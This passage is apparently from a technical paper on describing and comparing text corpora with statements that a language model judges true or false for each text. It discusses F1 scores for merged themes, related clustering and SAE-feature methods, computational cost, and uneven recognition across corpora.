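The scores for plants and animals are low because one theme merges the two topics. Each topic makes up about 7% of the texts, and the merged theme covers 14%. A theme that includes every text about plants and equally many about animals has an F1 score of 0.67 for plants, which is close to the measured score. "Music" covers 12% of the texts and "artist" covers 7%, and the low F1 score shows that the two groups overlap little.

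To compare two corpora, a researcher can use the version of the method that explains differences between groups. It trains a simple classifier whose only inputs are judgments of whether each statement is true of a text. If "mentions a room" has a large weight for hotel reviews, the statement helps distinguish them from headphone reviews. A statement that is often true in both corpora but has little weight may describe a shared theme.

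Related methods combine statements with clusters or SAE features. Feldhus and Kopf describe LLooM, a 2024 method by Lam and colleagues that uses embeddings and clustering to extract high-level concepts from texts. HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains an SAE on document embeddings and selects features that predict a label, such as a text's group. GPT-4o then describes the features in words.

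Testing a statement on every text has an advantage over clustering a pool of datasets because it can find a shared theme in texts whose embeddings are far apart. Once Zhong and colleagues' algorithm has proposed "complains about the price", for example, the language model can recognise the complaint in both a hotel review and a headphone review. But the algorithm still uses embeddings to find candidate statements, so if the embeddings mostly separate the sources, it may propose "is a hotel review" instead. Erasing the source from the embeddings beforehand might make it more likely to propose shared themes.

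The tests take more computation than a single pass through a reader model. Testing 14 statements on 2,048 texts requires 28,672 answers, and the search tests many other candidates along the way. An SAE computes all its features at once, including those for rare combinations that a language model may not propose. But a researcher can test a statement about a theme missing from the SAE's dictionary.

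The language model may also apply the same statement differently in different corpora. Suppose 20% of the texts in each corpus contain complaints about price, but the language model recognises 90% of the complaints in plain English reviews and only 60% in reviews full of slang. If there were no false positives, the theme would seem to occur in 18% of one corpus and 12% of the other. A researcher can detect this inconsistency by having people check a random sample from each corpus, including texts for which the language model answered no.
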